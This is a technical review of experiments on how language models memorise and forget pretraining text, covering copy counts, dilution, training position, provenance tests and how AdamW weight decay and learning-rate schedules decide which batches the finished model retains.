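The models use a slightly modified version of Meta's Llama 3 architecture and have 1 or 8 billion weights. Wei and colleagues trained models of each size on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. For each combination of size and token count, they trained a standard model on web text alone and a perturbed model on the same text, in nearly the same order, plus the insertions.

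| Inserted text | Test for memorisation |
|---|---|
| Passages of 1,000 characters from popular books, obscure books and recent Wikipedia articles | Loss on the passage |
| One of two sentences with the same meaning | Does the model give the inserted sentence the lower loss? |
| Biographies of invented people and of applicants to the European Court of Human Rights | Does the model supply a personal detail, given the text before it? |
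| Chats under invented user names | Does the model pick the right user name or persona out of ten? |
| Questions and answers from standard test sets | Does the model answer correctly? |

Copies already present in the web text would have made the counts inaccurate, so the researchers removed 7,540 documents that overlapped heavily with a planned insertion. For very short texts, such as test questions, this would have removed too many documents, so they instead dropped any question that already occurred in the corpus. A text with four planned copies should therefore have very close to four verbatim copies, whereas in the OLMo study the true number was unknown.

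Hubble inserted each text between two documents in a randomly chosen training sequence, with an end marker on either side, then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens. No sequence received more than one insertion, and no inserted text ran into the next sequence. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the shorter run. The perturbed models did as well as the standard ones on general benchmarks.

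### What random copy counts make possible

In ordinary training data, a sentence that occurs 256 times is usually also simple or formulaic, so a model might reproduce it for either reason. Wei and colleagues separated these two explanations by assigning each text at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies (only 0, 1, 16 or 256 in smaller datasets). The groups therefore differ on average only in the number of copies, so a consistent difference in the model's behaviour between groups must come from the copies. Texts with zero copies serve as matched controls.

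Random groups can still differ by luck, and the standard models provide a measure of how much. One test measured how often a passage the perturbed model had trained on had a lower loss than a zero-copy passage, where chance is 50%. For obscure-book passages inserted once, the 8-billion-weight perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 53.9%. The standard model scored 52.2% on the same passages without having seen any of them, so much of the small apparent effect was luck. For passages inserted 256 times, the perturbed model scored 100% and the standard model scored 54.5%.

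The design failed for one dataset, ELLie, which tests how models handle sentences with omitted words. Several of its questions share the same first sentence, so the random draw gave different copy counts to nearly identical questions. The perturbed models answered more than half of the zero-copy questions exactly right, while the standard models answered almost none. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded ELLie from the study of copy counts. A milder version of this problem affects the invented biographies, which all follow one template. The perturbed models predict even zero-copy biographies better than the standard models because they have learned the template. The proper baseline for a memorised biography is therefore a zero-copy biography in the same model.

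### Six runs that differ in timing

To test timing, the researchers trained six more perturbed models, each with 1 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens (48,000 steps). One model received the insertions only in the first half of the run, and another only in the second half. The other four received them within a single quarter (12,000 steps). Because the same texts appear in each run, comparing runs does not require finding early and late texts that are equally predictable.

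Wei and colleagues plot the results by data type and copy count but do not tabulate them. Across the tests, models that saw the inserted texts early in training showed less memorisation than models that saw them late. The model given the texts in the first quarter of training showed none by the end, and the model given them in the last quarter showed more than the model given them throughout.

Some of the data types provide better evidence about extraction than others. For book and Wikipedia passages, the timing plots show loss, which measures how well the model predicts a passage but not whether it would recite it. The biographies come closer to testing extraction because the model has to generate a birthplace or an email address. It gets credit if the right words appear anywhere in its output, which is a looser standard than an exact match of 50 tokens. The chats provide little evidence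 about timing, at least when the task is to choose a persona, because even the 8-billion-parameter models' accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

An exact-match test on the passages would also have missed some of the effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage produced a statistically significant drop in the model's loss on that passage, but exact reproduction increased only with 16 or more copies. Allegro Lab's *Hubble* repository, which accompanies the models, includes exact-match tests with prefixes of 25 to 100 tokens, so other researchers can run them on the timing models.

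The model may have failed to recall first-quarter text because it never memorised it, as it was still learning the basics of English, or because it memorised the text and then lost it. The intermediate checkpoints, saved every 2,000 steps, favour the second explanation. Wei and colleagues followed texts with 256 copies through the four runs in which insertions stopped before the end of training, measuring the loss on Wikipedia passages and the preference for the inserted sentence over its paraphrase. In all four runs, memorisation rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended, and then declined.

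This shows that a model can memorise a text it sees 256 times in the first quarter of training, and that later training weakens the memory. The researchers give no such curves for texts with only a few copies, so weaker initial learning may still explain part of the difference for those texts.

### Late, dense or both?

The last-quarter model differs from the model with insertions throughout in more than timing. Squeezing the same copies into a quarter of the run makes them four times as dense, with about 68 inserted texts per batch instead of 17. If a text has 16 copies at random places in some stretch of training, they divide the stretch into 17 gaps of equal average length. This gives the following averages:

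| Where the 16 copies fall | Steps between copies | Steps after the last copy |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the 100-billion-token run | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| First quarter of that run | 700 | 36,700 |
| Last quarter of that run | 700 | 700 |
| Anywhere in the 500-billion-token run | 14,000 | 14,000 |

When a text's copies are all inserted in the last quarter of training, the model has less time to forget between copies and after the last one than when they are spread over the whole run. Both differences should increase memorisation, and the experiment can't separate their effects, so the finding that late insertion is worse than even spacing doesn't measure the effect of lateness alone.

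The first and last quarters are a fair comparison because the copies are equally dense in both, so the only differences are their position and whatever else changes with it over a run. The first-quarter result also shows that density alone does not make memorization permanent, since the final model did not retain those texts.

The copy counts would allow a further test, of whether earlier copies still have an effect at the end of training. A text with 64 copies spread across the whole run has about 16 of them in the last quarter. It could be compared with a text that has 16 copies, all in the last quarter. Recent density is the same for both, but the first text also has about 48 earlier copies. If those copies still have an effect, the first text should be memorized better. Wei and colleagues do not report this comparison, but it needs only the models they have already released.

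Dense insertion could in principle cause another problem if some inserted texts affected how well the model memorised others. Wei and colleagues trained three models with only one category of insertions each (copyright, privacy or test questions), and these behaved like the model with all three, but the insertions were spread over the whole run. *Train Once, Answer All* provides evidence at higher density. Its ten experiments shared one training run, so Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained an intermediate checkpoint with about 1% of the data replaced by the texts of one experiment at a time. They found no significant effect on the other experiments' outcomes. In Hubble's quarter-length windows, the insertions make up only about 0.3% of the tokens.

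### Dilution

Hubble's main experiment varied the size of the training corpus. The 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token models were trained on the same inserted texts, with the same number of copies of each, but the copies were five times as far apart in the longer run. For texts with equal numbers of copies, the 500-billion-token model memorised less on nearly all tests, including those for copyrighted text, personal details and test questions. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. They conclude that the risk depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, so a password that appears once in a small corpus is more exposed than the same password in a large one.

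The difference is largest at intermediate copy counts. In the shorter run, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the 8-billion-weight model to get nearly all the personal details right when prompted with most of it. Even the longer run offers little protection when a passage is repeated enough times. With 256 copies, comparing losses separated inserted passages from unseen ones perfectly or almost perfectly at both model sizes.

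Forgetting would explain the effect of dilution as well as that of timing. In the longer run, the model has five times as many updates in which to forget a text, both between copies and after the last one. A text inserted once is followed on average by 24,000 steps in the shorter run and about 119,000 in the longer one.

Relative frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because the first-quarter and last-quarter models were trained on the same copies in a corpus of the same size, yet the outcomes differed. The dilution experiment could not separate relative frequency from spacing, because the two are equivalent when copies are spread evenly. The timing runs do separate them, and they suggest that a larger corpus helps mainly because the model trains on more other text between the copies and after them. This is not proof, since the longer run also produces a better model overall, which may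 handle a rare text differently.

### Schedule, seeds and model size

In the timing runs, the learning rate rose to its peak over the first 2,400 steps, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. On average, it was about six times as high in the first quarter of the run as in the last. The model retained the late texts better even though the lower learning rate put them at a disadvantage. But the smaller updates at the end of the run may also have overwritten less of what the model had just learned. The experiment measures the combined effect under one schedule and can't separate these influences. It also didn't include a cooldown to zero or a switch to selected data, so it doesn't directly show what happens to text seen in such a final phase.

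Wei and colleagues describe one run for each window, with no repeats using other random seeds. Each run's estimates are precise because thousands of texts were inserted, but random variation in the run could affect all of them. A small difference between two neighbouring windows could therefore be noise. The contrast between the first and last quarters is less likely to be noise, because it appears in several kinds of text and four separately trained models show the same rise and decline. Repeating the two runs would take little compute by the project's standards. Each took about 1,130 GPU-hours, and the pair would take less than a third of the GPU-hours of one 8-billion-weight run on the same amount of data.

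An experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* used a different schedule, in which the learning rate stayed roughly constant for 90% of the run. Bordt and Pawelczyk watermarked some training texts by adding faint random noise to the numbers that represent their tokens, then tested whether the model carried a trace of that noise. With the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, they detected later watermarks more often than earlier ones. This is independent evidence that recent data marks a model more strongly, although detecting a trace of noise does not show that a passage can be extracted.

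Model size is a more serious limit, because all six timing models have about 1 billion weights and larger models memorise from fewer copies. After 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-weight model scored 73.2% on the loss comparison for obscure books with 16 copies, while the 1-billion-weight model needed 64 copies to reach 73.0%. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger models also forget less over the course of training. A large model might therefore still remember text from the first quarter that the small one had lost. Late text would probably still be remembered better, but early text may not be forgotten completely.

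A longer run has the opposite effect. In Hubble, the 36,000 updates after the first quarter of training were enough to erase the texts inserted in that quarter. In the OLMo 2 7B run, 36,000 updates are less than 4% of pretraining. If forgetting depends on the number of later updates rather than the fraction of the run, even a text from the middle of a run that long is followed by far more updates than any text in Hubble was, and only texts from the last few percent would be especially exposed. The larger model's better memory would offset some of this, but Hubble has no timing runs of different lengths or model sizes to show how much.

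The experiment also provides more evidence about repeated texts than about unique ones. The forgetting curves are for texts with 256 copies, and few private letters have that many. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on some of the test sets. But after 500 billion tokens, the loss comparison for the 1-billion-weight model was close to chance for single copies: 52.0% for passages from obscure books, 50.6% for invented biographies and 49.9% for test questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

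### The advice to put sensitive text early

Wei and colleagues recommend that developers dilute sensitive data in a larger corpus and place it early in training. The fair comparison between the quarters supports placing it early rather than late. The forgetting curves also give a reason to prefer the beginning to the middle, the position Leybzon and Kervadec had tentatively recommended. The model forgets text from the middle in the same way, but has less training left in which to forget it.

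Placing a text early only helps if it doesn't appear again later in training. The first-quarter model was trained on no further copies after step 12,000, but in a shuffled web corpus a widely copied address or news story keeps reappearing. Moving one copy to the start and missing the others changes little, because the last copy may still fall near the end. Developers would have to find all the copies to place them early, and at that point they could also delete them.

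A text that fails Hubble's tests may still be recoverable. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what the models have memorised. For example, each biography gives an invented person a long random identifier. The perturbed models could generate this identifier when the prompt contained the whole biography up to that point, but when given only the person's name, they continued with a generic statement, even though the identifier was still stored in their weights.

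## Forgetting after exposure and the trace of training order

Hubble's checkpoints lie 2,000 steps apart, and its forgetting curves come from texts with 256 copies. Studying a text that occurs only once requires finer measurements. What remains of it at the end of training depends on how much the exposure raises the text's probability and how much of that gain the model later loses. Late text could have the advantage in either. In Pythia, where researchers have measured both, early exposures produce larger gains, but more of the gain from late text remains at the end of training because the model has had less time to forget it.

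### The first two hundred steps

The most detailed curve for a single exposure comes from Jing Huang's experiment on OLMo 2 7B, published in Potts (2026), *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*. Huang inserted a text once and continued training for 200 steps. The loss on the text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 steps, then rose slightly and fluctuated between 2.50 and 2.55 from step 50 onwards. Without the insertion, it stayed between 2.73 and 2.76. After 200 steps, the model had lost only a tenth to a quarter of what it had gained. The loss probably keeps falling for a while after the exposure because the optimiser spreads each update over the following steps. Potts does not state the batch size, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary pretraining.

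Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) had already found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that batch size matters a good deal. They took the step-80,000 checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B and continued training with a new passage in the first batch. They repeated this with 16 passages from web pages published after the Pile was complete. Every ten steps, they prompted the model with stretches of the passage, 8 to 64 tokens long, and counted how many of the following tokens it reproduced under greedy decoding before its first mistake. The longest such run was their measure of memorisation.

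With eight sequences per batch, the models reproduced more than 20 tokens. With 32 they reproduced around 15 to 20, and with 128 only about ten. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, when the 6.9B model still reproduced an average of only 12 tokens at the largest batch size. When the researchers shuffled a passage's tokens, the models reproduced about five at any batch size. Each update averages over the batch, so one sequence makes up an eighth of a batch of eight but less than a thousandth of a real Pythia batch, which has 1,024 sequences. Huang and colleagues conclude that a Pythia model with 6.9B parameters or fewer is extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage word for word from one exposure in pretraining.

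Their experiment may even overstate the effect of one exposure. They started it with a fresh optimiser and put the inserted passage in the first batch. They note elsewhere in the paper that resetting the optimiser gives the first few batches an unduly large effect.

Huang and colleagues searched the sequences that Pythia 6.9B could reproduce for texts it seemed to have memorised from one exposure. About 94% of the sequences occurred at least once in every five million training examples, and so many times over a full run. The researchers checked the remaining 6% by hand. Just over half were filled-in templates, a fifth were variants of other texts with different spacing or punctuation, and the rest were number sequences, repetitions or combinations of stock phrases. Either the search had missed further copies, or an earlier checkpoint could already produce the text before training on it. One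 exposure thus clearly affects the loss on a passage, but rarely enables the model to reproduce it.

### The longer forgetting curve

Two hundred steps are a tiny part of a pretraining run. *Memorization Without Overfitting* tracked forgetting for much longer, although on a small dataset of about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia that the models saw repeatedly. At a chosen point, the researchers trained the model once on held-out text, then resumed normal training. They measured the share of held-out tokens that the model ranked first, given the correct preceding text.

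For a model with 125 million weights, this share was around 0.4 just after the exposure and fell towards 0.3, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The researchers call the level at which the curve flattens the forgetting baseline. It was higher in larger models, so they conclude that larger models forget less. But the baseline is a raw accuracy, and larger models also predict more tokens correctly in text they have never seen, so some of the difference may come from better prediction rather than better retention.

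They inserted the held-out text at epoch 14, 39 or 63 (an epoch is one pass through the dataset). The baselines differed by only about a thousandth, so they concluded that the position of the text made no difference. In Potts's reading of the same curves, accuracy on the text started slightly higher when the exposure came earlier, but for some time afterwards the most recently inserted text had the highest accuracy at any given epoch. Both readings can be right. If all the curves fall to the same level, position matters only while accuracy on a text is still falling, and at the end of training that is true only of the latest texts.

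Repeating the exposure raised the baseline by about a hundredth, while the spacing between repetitions barely affected it. If this result carries over to large-scale pretraining, recency did more than density to increase memorisation in Hubble's last-quarter model.

In many of these experiments, the model's loss on the inserted text kept rising after accuracy levelled off. The model still ranked the correct token first equally often but gave correct tokens less probability. Forgetting may not be the only reason, since a model trained on a small dataset this many times overfits, which raises its loss on any other text.

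### Measuring the gain and the forgetting separately

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured both quantities in real pretraining runs. The obstacle is that a model's loss on a text falls during training whether or not the text is in the data, because the model is improving in general. Lesci and colleagues removed this trend with a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences:

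effect = [Y(trained text, now) − Y(trained text, before exposure)] − [Y(unseen text, now) − Y(unseen text, before exposure)]

Y is the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. In an invented example, the log-likelihood per token rises from −2.50 to −2.38 on a group of training texts and from −2.55 to −2.47 on unseen texts over the same steps. The training texts gain 0.12 and the unseen texts 0.08, so exposure accounts for the difference of 0.04. This estimate requires that the two groups would improve at the same rate without exposure. That is a weaker condition than matched controls have to meet, because the groups can differ in how predictable they are at the start.

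The researchers applied this to the deduplicated Pythia models during their first pass through the data, which took about 95,000 steps. They sampled 100 sequences from every block of 1,000 steps, added 2,000 unseen sequences, and scored them all at 96 checkpoints.

The gain at exposure was largest early in the run and shrank later, roughly in line with the learning rate. Because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the first measurement came about 500 steps after exposure on average, and some of the initial peak had probably faded by then.

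Much of the remaining gain then disappeared. In Pythia 6.9B, the effect on a block from around step 60,000 fell to between a quarter and a third of its initial value and then stayed roughly level. Averaged over all blocks, the decline levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models gained more and retained more, but the method detected no retained gain in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights. At the end of the first pass through the training data, memorisation was strongest for the most recent blocks, and many older blocks no longer differed significantly from unseen text.

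If an early text keeps at most a third of its gain, as in these figures, a text from the last few hundred steps will have the larger gain at the end of training even if its exposure had only half the initial effect. Lesci and colleagues therefore advise developers to put text that the model should not memorise into early batches. Wei and colleagues later gave the same advice based on evidence from Hubble.

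One result seems to contradict the claim that early exposures register more strongly. Huang and colleagues also continued training two Pythia models from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000, repeatedly inserting passages into the data. After the same number of copies, the models that started from later checkpoints could recite longer stretches. But recitation length also depends on how good the model already is. A better model starts with a higher probability for most of the correct tokens, so it needs a smaller gain from exposure to rank them first, and it can predict some without having seen the passage. In one of their analyses, a model that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that counted as memorised. A better starting point cannot be the whole explanation, since the later models also did better on shuffled passages, where knowledge of English helps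 little. The models also had time to forget between copies, so the experiment does not separate gain from retention. It does suggest that early text has a further disadvantage in extraction tests, because a weak model needs a larger gain to reproduce it.

### The order of training in the finished model

If every exposure leaves a trace that fades, a finished model should on average give higher probability to texts it saw later. Potts shows this for batches from steps 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of one run. At step 80,000 the model had the lowest loss on the batch from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. Its loss was highest on the batch from step 100,000, which it had not yet seen. By step 140,000 the five losses were closer together but still ordered by how recently the model had seen each batch. A model that had trained on the data in a different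 order had practically the same loss on all five.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, built a statistical test on this pattern to let developers prove that someone else's model derives from their own. They compare language models to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing remain under the new.

The test takes a random sample of training texts and ranks them twice, once by training step and once by the log-likelihood that the finished model gives them. It then computes Spearman's rank correlation:

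ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of texts and each d is the difference between a text's two ranks. The correlation ρ is 1 if the rankings agree perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this high for a model unrelated to the training order. To calculate it, one compares ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)) with the t-distribution.

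Most of the variation in log-likelihood is unrelated to memorization, since a legal formula is easier to predict than a poem. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore subtract the log-likelihood that a second, independent model assigns to the same text. The best reference is a model of similar ability trained on nearly the same data in another order. In a comparison on 20 million tokens from the deduplicated Pythia 6.9B, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the ordinary Pythia 6.9B as the reference. With Llama 3 8B, which a different developer trained on different data, it fell only to 0.008.

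For their main Pythia results they used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens. The two versions of Pythia saw largely the same texts in different orders, so each can serve as a control for the other:

| Model | p-value for its own training order | p-value for the other version's order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 10⁻²³ | 0.15 |
| Pythia 1.4B, deduplicated | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.96 |
| Pythia 12B | 10⁻¹⁸⁴ | 0.95 |
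| Pythia 12B, deduplicated | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ | 0.93 |

The control also shows that repeated texts do not explain the correlation. When a sequence occurred more than once, the researchers used its last position. Repeated texts are easier to predict and more likely to have a late last copy, which could create a correlation without any forgetting. But models trained on the same texts in a different order would then show the correlation too, and the control models do not.

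The test also revealed a mislabelled model. The log-likelihoods of the supposedly deduplicated Pythia 2.8B follow the order of the original data (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰) and show no relation to the deduplicated order. Lesci and colleagues had left this model out of their study because its checkpoints did not seem to match its data.

The trace of training order also lasts through further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues took texts from the first 70,000 steps of the deduplicated Pythia 6.9B and tested the model after another 70,000 steps. They still obtained a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶ from 40,000 short sequences. Lesci and colleagues could not distinguish older blocks from unseen text, but the two results are compatible because 100 sequences per block are too few to reveal a small effect. In the first OLMo 7B, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on 544 billion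 further tokens.

Most fine-tuned models also retain the trace. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other developers had derived from Pythia or OLMo by further training, for example to follow instructions. For 25 of the 29 Pythia derivatives, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower on at least one pass through the data. The other four were among the smallest models in the test, and three of them had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. All 12 OLMo derivatives had p-values below 10⁻⁴.

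This natural experiment, which the earlier Pythia and OLMo studies had not done, shows that training position affects what a model retains. It also suggests that Pythia's null result was due to the strict exact-match criterion.

But the effect is small. The correlations lie between 0.001 and 0.1, and the p-values are tiny mainly because the samples are large. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.0008 with 100,000 texts and about 10⁻²³ with a million. At that correlation, the later of two randomly chosen texts has the higher score about 50.3% of the time, and even at a correlation of 0.1 it does so only about 53% of the time.

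### A trace in the activations

Recency also affects a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in six stages on questions and answers about famous people. They replaced the names with invented aliases and assigned each alias to one stage. They then asked the model newly worded questions about the aliases and averaged its activations for each stage's aliases. When projected onto a suitable plane, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

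A linear probe, which classifies activations by a weighted sum, could tell first-stage aliases from last-stage ones with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases not used to fit it. When the researchers trained the model again on one stage's data, that stage moved to the recent end of the line. After 30 more epochs of training on all six stages mixed together, the probe still reached about 63% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Differences in activation size or model confidence did not fully account for the result. The researchers kept the learning rate constant and used no weight decay, so a trace of recency can arise without a falling learning rate or the steady shrinking of old updates.

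The experiment is only loosely related to extraction. It involved fine-tuning on facts about aliases, not pretraining on passages of text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the activations revealed the stage at which the model had seen a particular training question, but accuracy was only about 60%, and the signal vanished after mixed training. The activations show when the model learned about a subject much more clearly than when it saw a given sentence.

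### Why a lower loss is not yet extraction

The OLMo 2 curve shows that a model's memory of a text can be measurable but far too weak for the text to be extracted. If the average loss applied to a 50-token suffix, the fall from 2.74 to 2.48 would make that suffix about 440,000 times as probable, but would only raise its probability from 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵⁴. To appear once in a thousand samples, the suffix would need a loss of about 0.14 per token.

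The same shift matters far more for a text near the threshold. If its loss falls from 0.14 to 0.12, its suffix becomes 2.7 times as likely, rising from about 0.0009 to 0.0025. A late position can therefore move such a text past the threshold. Most texts near the threshold are ones the model can predict well anyway or has seen several times.

An average also hides how the effect is distributed. If one late text in 10,000 became fully extractable, with its loss falling by 2.5, and the others did not change, the average loss would fall by only 0.00025, which would be easy to miss. The average would fall much more if every late text's loss fell by 0.02, yet it's possible that none would become extractable. Rank correlations have the same limitation because they mostly reflect the many ordinary texts, not the few at the extreme.

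When Lesci and colleagues replaced log-likelihood with the share of tokens that the model ranked highest, most of the immediate effect of exposure in Pythia 410M disappeared. Training on a text had raised the probability of its tokens, but seldom by enough to change which token the model ranked highest.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested whether training order can be detected in text that a model generates. They had the deduplicated Pythia 6.9B continue 16-token openings from the Pile and counted how often runs of up to eight tokens in the output also occurred in each training batch. At step 100,000, the output overlapped more with recent batches than with old ones, but showing this reliably took millions of tokens. With 19.2 million tokens, the median p-value was 0.00026. After 43,000 more steps, the same amount of output gave a p-value of 0.29, so the order of those earlier batches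 was no longer detectable. The model's probabilities preserved the order far longer than its output did. For someone who can only read the output, recency gives a small and temporary advantage, at least on average and for such short runs of tokens.

### Memorised texts that stop surfacing

A model can also stop reproducing a text that its weights still store. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied texts that Pythia 1B and Amber had apparently seen only once, early in training. They excluded texts that a compression program could shrink by more than a fifth, or that had a match of 30 or more tokens elsewhere in the data they searched. They gave the model 32 tokens of a text and counted the edits needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the original, then repeated this at later checkpoints.

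The number of edits fluctuated around a stable average rather than growing, as it should have if the model forgot steadily. Texts moved closer to the original as often as they moved away. Some texts that a model could not reproduce at step 10,000 appeared almost word for word within the next 10,000 steps, though the search had found no further copies. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. Tests that required access to the weights indicated that the texts had been stored in the model all along, but drawing 200 samples at each of four randomness settings did not reliably reproduce them. The model also had a markedly lower loss on them than on other texts from the same period, so a developer can find likely cases by measuring loss even when the prefix test fails.

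The stable average is weaker evidence against forgetting than it appears. The vast majority of the texts were not memorised at either of the first two checkpoints, and a model that already produces unrelated text has nothing left to forget. The first measurement also came some time after the exposures, so the fastest forgetting may already have happened. A stable average after that point is compatible with the levelling-off that Lesci and colleagues found.

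It is also doubtful that the model saw all these texts only once. Two of the examples that Duan and colleagues print are an automatic message from an Ubuntu help channel and a disclaimer from a product-review blog. Texts of both kinds exist in many slightly different versions, which a search for long exact matches can miss. Huang and colleagues found mostly such templates and variants when they checked supposed cases of memorisation from a single exposure.

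## How the optimiser and learning rate decide which batches are retained

In Pythia, the gain from an exposure roughly followed the learning rate, and later training removed much of it. Every Pythia model had the same type of schedule, so these results don't show where the best-retained text would lie under a different one. Researchers at Cerebras Systems have since trained several hundred models with different schedules and optimiser settings. They found that these settings largely determine which part of the run the finished model retains best. This is usually a late part, but sometimes one well before the end.

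### The re-evaluation curve

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, take a finished model, run it over all the batches of its own training run in the original order, and record the loss on each:

L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

Here B_t is the batch from step t, and θ_T are the weights after the last step, T. The training re-evaluation curve plots these losses against t. An ordinary training curve shows the loss on each batch when the model first reaches it, so it falls as the model improves. In the re-evaluation curve, every loss comes from the final model, so general improvement cannot produce a slope. Because the batches are random draws from the same data, a dip in the smoothed curve shows that the model has retained the batches from that part of training better than the rest.

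Kuditipudi and colleagues used the same logic when they tested for traces of training order. In the new study, Bergsma and colleagues also controlled the training runs. They computed 578 curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights, trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per weight, and varied the schedule, peak learning rate, weight decay and batch size.

The finished models predicted early batches about as well as text they had never seen, and the curves dipped into a valley later in the run. The curves would have been flat if the models had retained all batches equally. The position and width of the valley depended on the optimiser settings.

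### The final weights as an average of updates

These models, like most language models, used an optimiser called AdamW. At each step it changes the weights as follows:

θ_t = (1 − η_t λ) × θ_{t−1} − η_t × u_t

η_t is the learning rate at step t, and λ is the weight-decay setting, for which 0.1 is a common default. The optimiser computes the direction u_t from the current batch and running averages over recent ones. The first term shrinks the existing weights a little, and the second adds the new update.

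Every later step therefore also shrinks what an earlier update contributed. Suppose, unrealistically, that each step shrinks the weights by 10%. After three steps, 81% of the first update remains, 90% of the second and all of the third. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, recognised that this makes the weights an exponential moving average of past updates, an average in which older entries count for less and less. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, extended the result to learning rates that change during training. Applying the equation repeatedly from the first step to the last gives

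θ_T = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_T x_T

where x_i is the update direction from step i divided by −λ. (The first term stands for the random initial weights.) The coefficient of update i is

c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_{i+1} λ) × (1 − η_{i+2} λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

The coefficients add up to one, so they can be read as shares of the final model. The factor η_i λ is the size of the update when the model sees the batch, and the product of the remaining factors is the proportion of that update that survives to the end of training. These two quantities correspond to the gain and the forgetting that Lesci and colleagues measured separately in Pythia. A high learning rate makes the model learn more from the current batch but also forget all earlier batches faster.

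At a constant learning rate, the average reaches back over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing by the length of the run gives the timescale as a fraction of training:

τ = 1 / (η λ T) = B / (η λ D)

B is the number of tokens per batch and D is the number in the whole run. When the learning rate varies, η is its peak value. A learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1 shrink the weights by 0.003% per step, so the average reaches back about 33,000 steps. In a run of 111,000 steps, τ is 0.3. With the same settings in a run of 930,000 steps, the length of OLMo 2 7B's pretraining, τ would be 0.036.

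The formula for τ can be tested because different combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay can produce the same timescale. Bergsma and colleagues varied each setting separately in models with 610 million weights. Runs with equal τ had curves of nearly the same shape, whichever setting was varied. As τ increased, the valley moved earlier in the run. The match also held across model sizes when the number of tokens per weight was the same, up to a model with 3.3 billion weights that took a thousand times as much computation to train as the smallest.

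AdamW also retains information through momentum, a running average of recent gradients. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) distinguishes momentum, which controls how long the optimiser's state keeps information about past gradients, from weight decay, which controls how quickly the weights lose it. With a typical momentum coefficient of 0.9, a gradient's contribution to the running average halves about every seven steps, far too quickly to explain differences between quarters of a run. Changing the momentum settings or removing momentum barely altered the shape of the re-evaluation curve.

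### A worked example

Suppose that τ is 0.3 and the learning rate is constant, and let t now stand for the fraction of the run completed. An update at position t has gone through all the shrinking in the remaining 1 − t of the run. Compared with the last update, its weight is approximately

e^(−(1 − t)/τ)

This always makes later updates count for more, with values of about 0.08 for an update a quarter of the way through, 0.19 at the halfway point and 0.43 at three-quarters.

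Now suppose that the learning rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero, ignoring the warm-up. The update at position t is then proportional to 1 − t. The shrinking that follows depends on the sum of all later learning rates, which is the area of a triangle, (1 − t)²/2. The weight is therefore proportional to

(1 − t) × e^(−(1 − t)² / (2τ))

As training proceeds, the first factor falls because updates get smaller, while the second rises because less shrinking remains. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − t)² = τ, so the weight peaks at t = 1 − √τ. For τ = 0.3, the peak is about 45% of the way through the run.

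| Position in the run | Constant rate: weight relative to the last update | Linear decay to zero: weight relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 75% | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.03 |

When the learning rate decays to zero, an update from the last hundredth of the run contributes far less than one from the beginning. A shorter timescale moves the peak later, so if τ were 0.036, as in the long run above, the peak would come 81% of the way through training.

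### Why the curve bottoms out later than this

The measured loss curves only partly match these weights. In one set of runs with decay to zero, the settings give a τ of about 0.10, which puts the largest weight about 70% of the way through training, allowing for the warm-up. The finished model instead had its lowest average loss on the last tenth of the data, although the curve rose at the very end.

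The average shows how much of an old update remains in the weights, but not whether the update still helps. *Straight to Zero* acknowledges this gap, because each update depends on the weights at the time but the formula treats it as fixed. Bergsma and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of the loss, in which each batch has a minimum near the current weights and its update moves the weights towards that minimum. As training continues on other batches, the weights move elsewhere, and the nearest minimum for the old batch may then lie in a different direction. What remains of the old update can become useless or even raise the loss on its own batch. They call this minimiser drift. It affects early updates most because the model changes so much after them.

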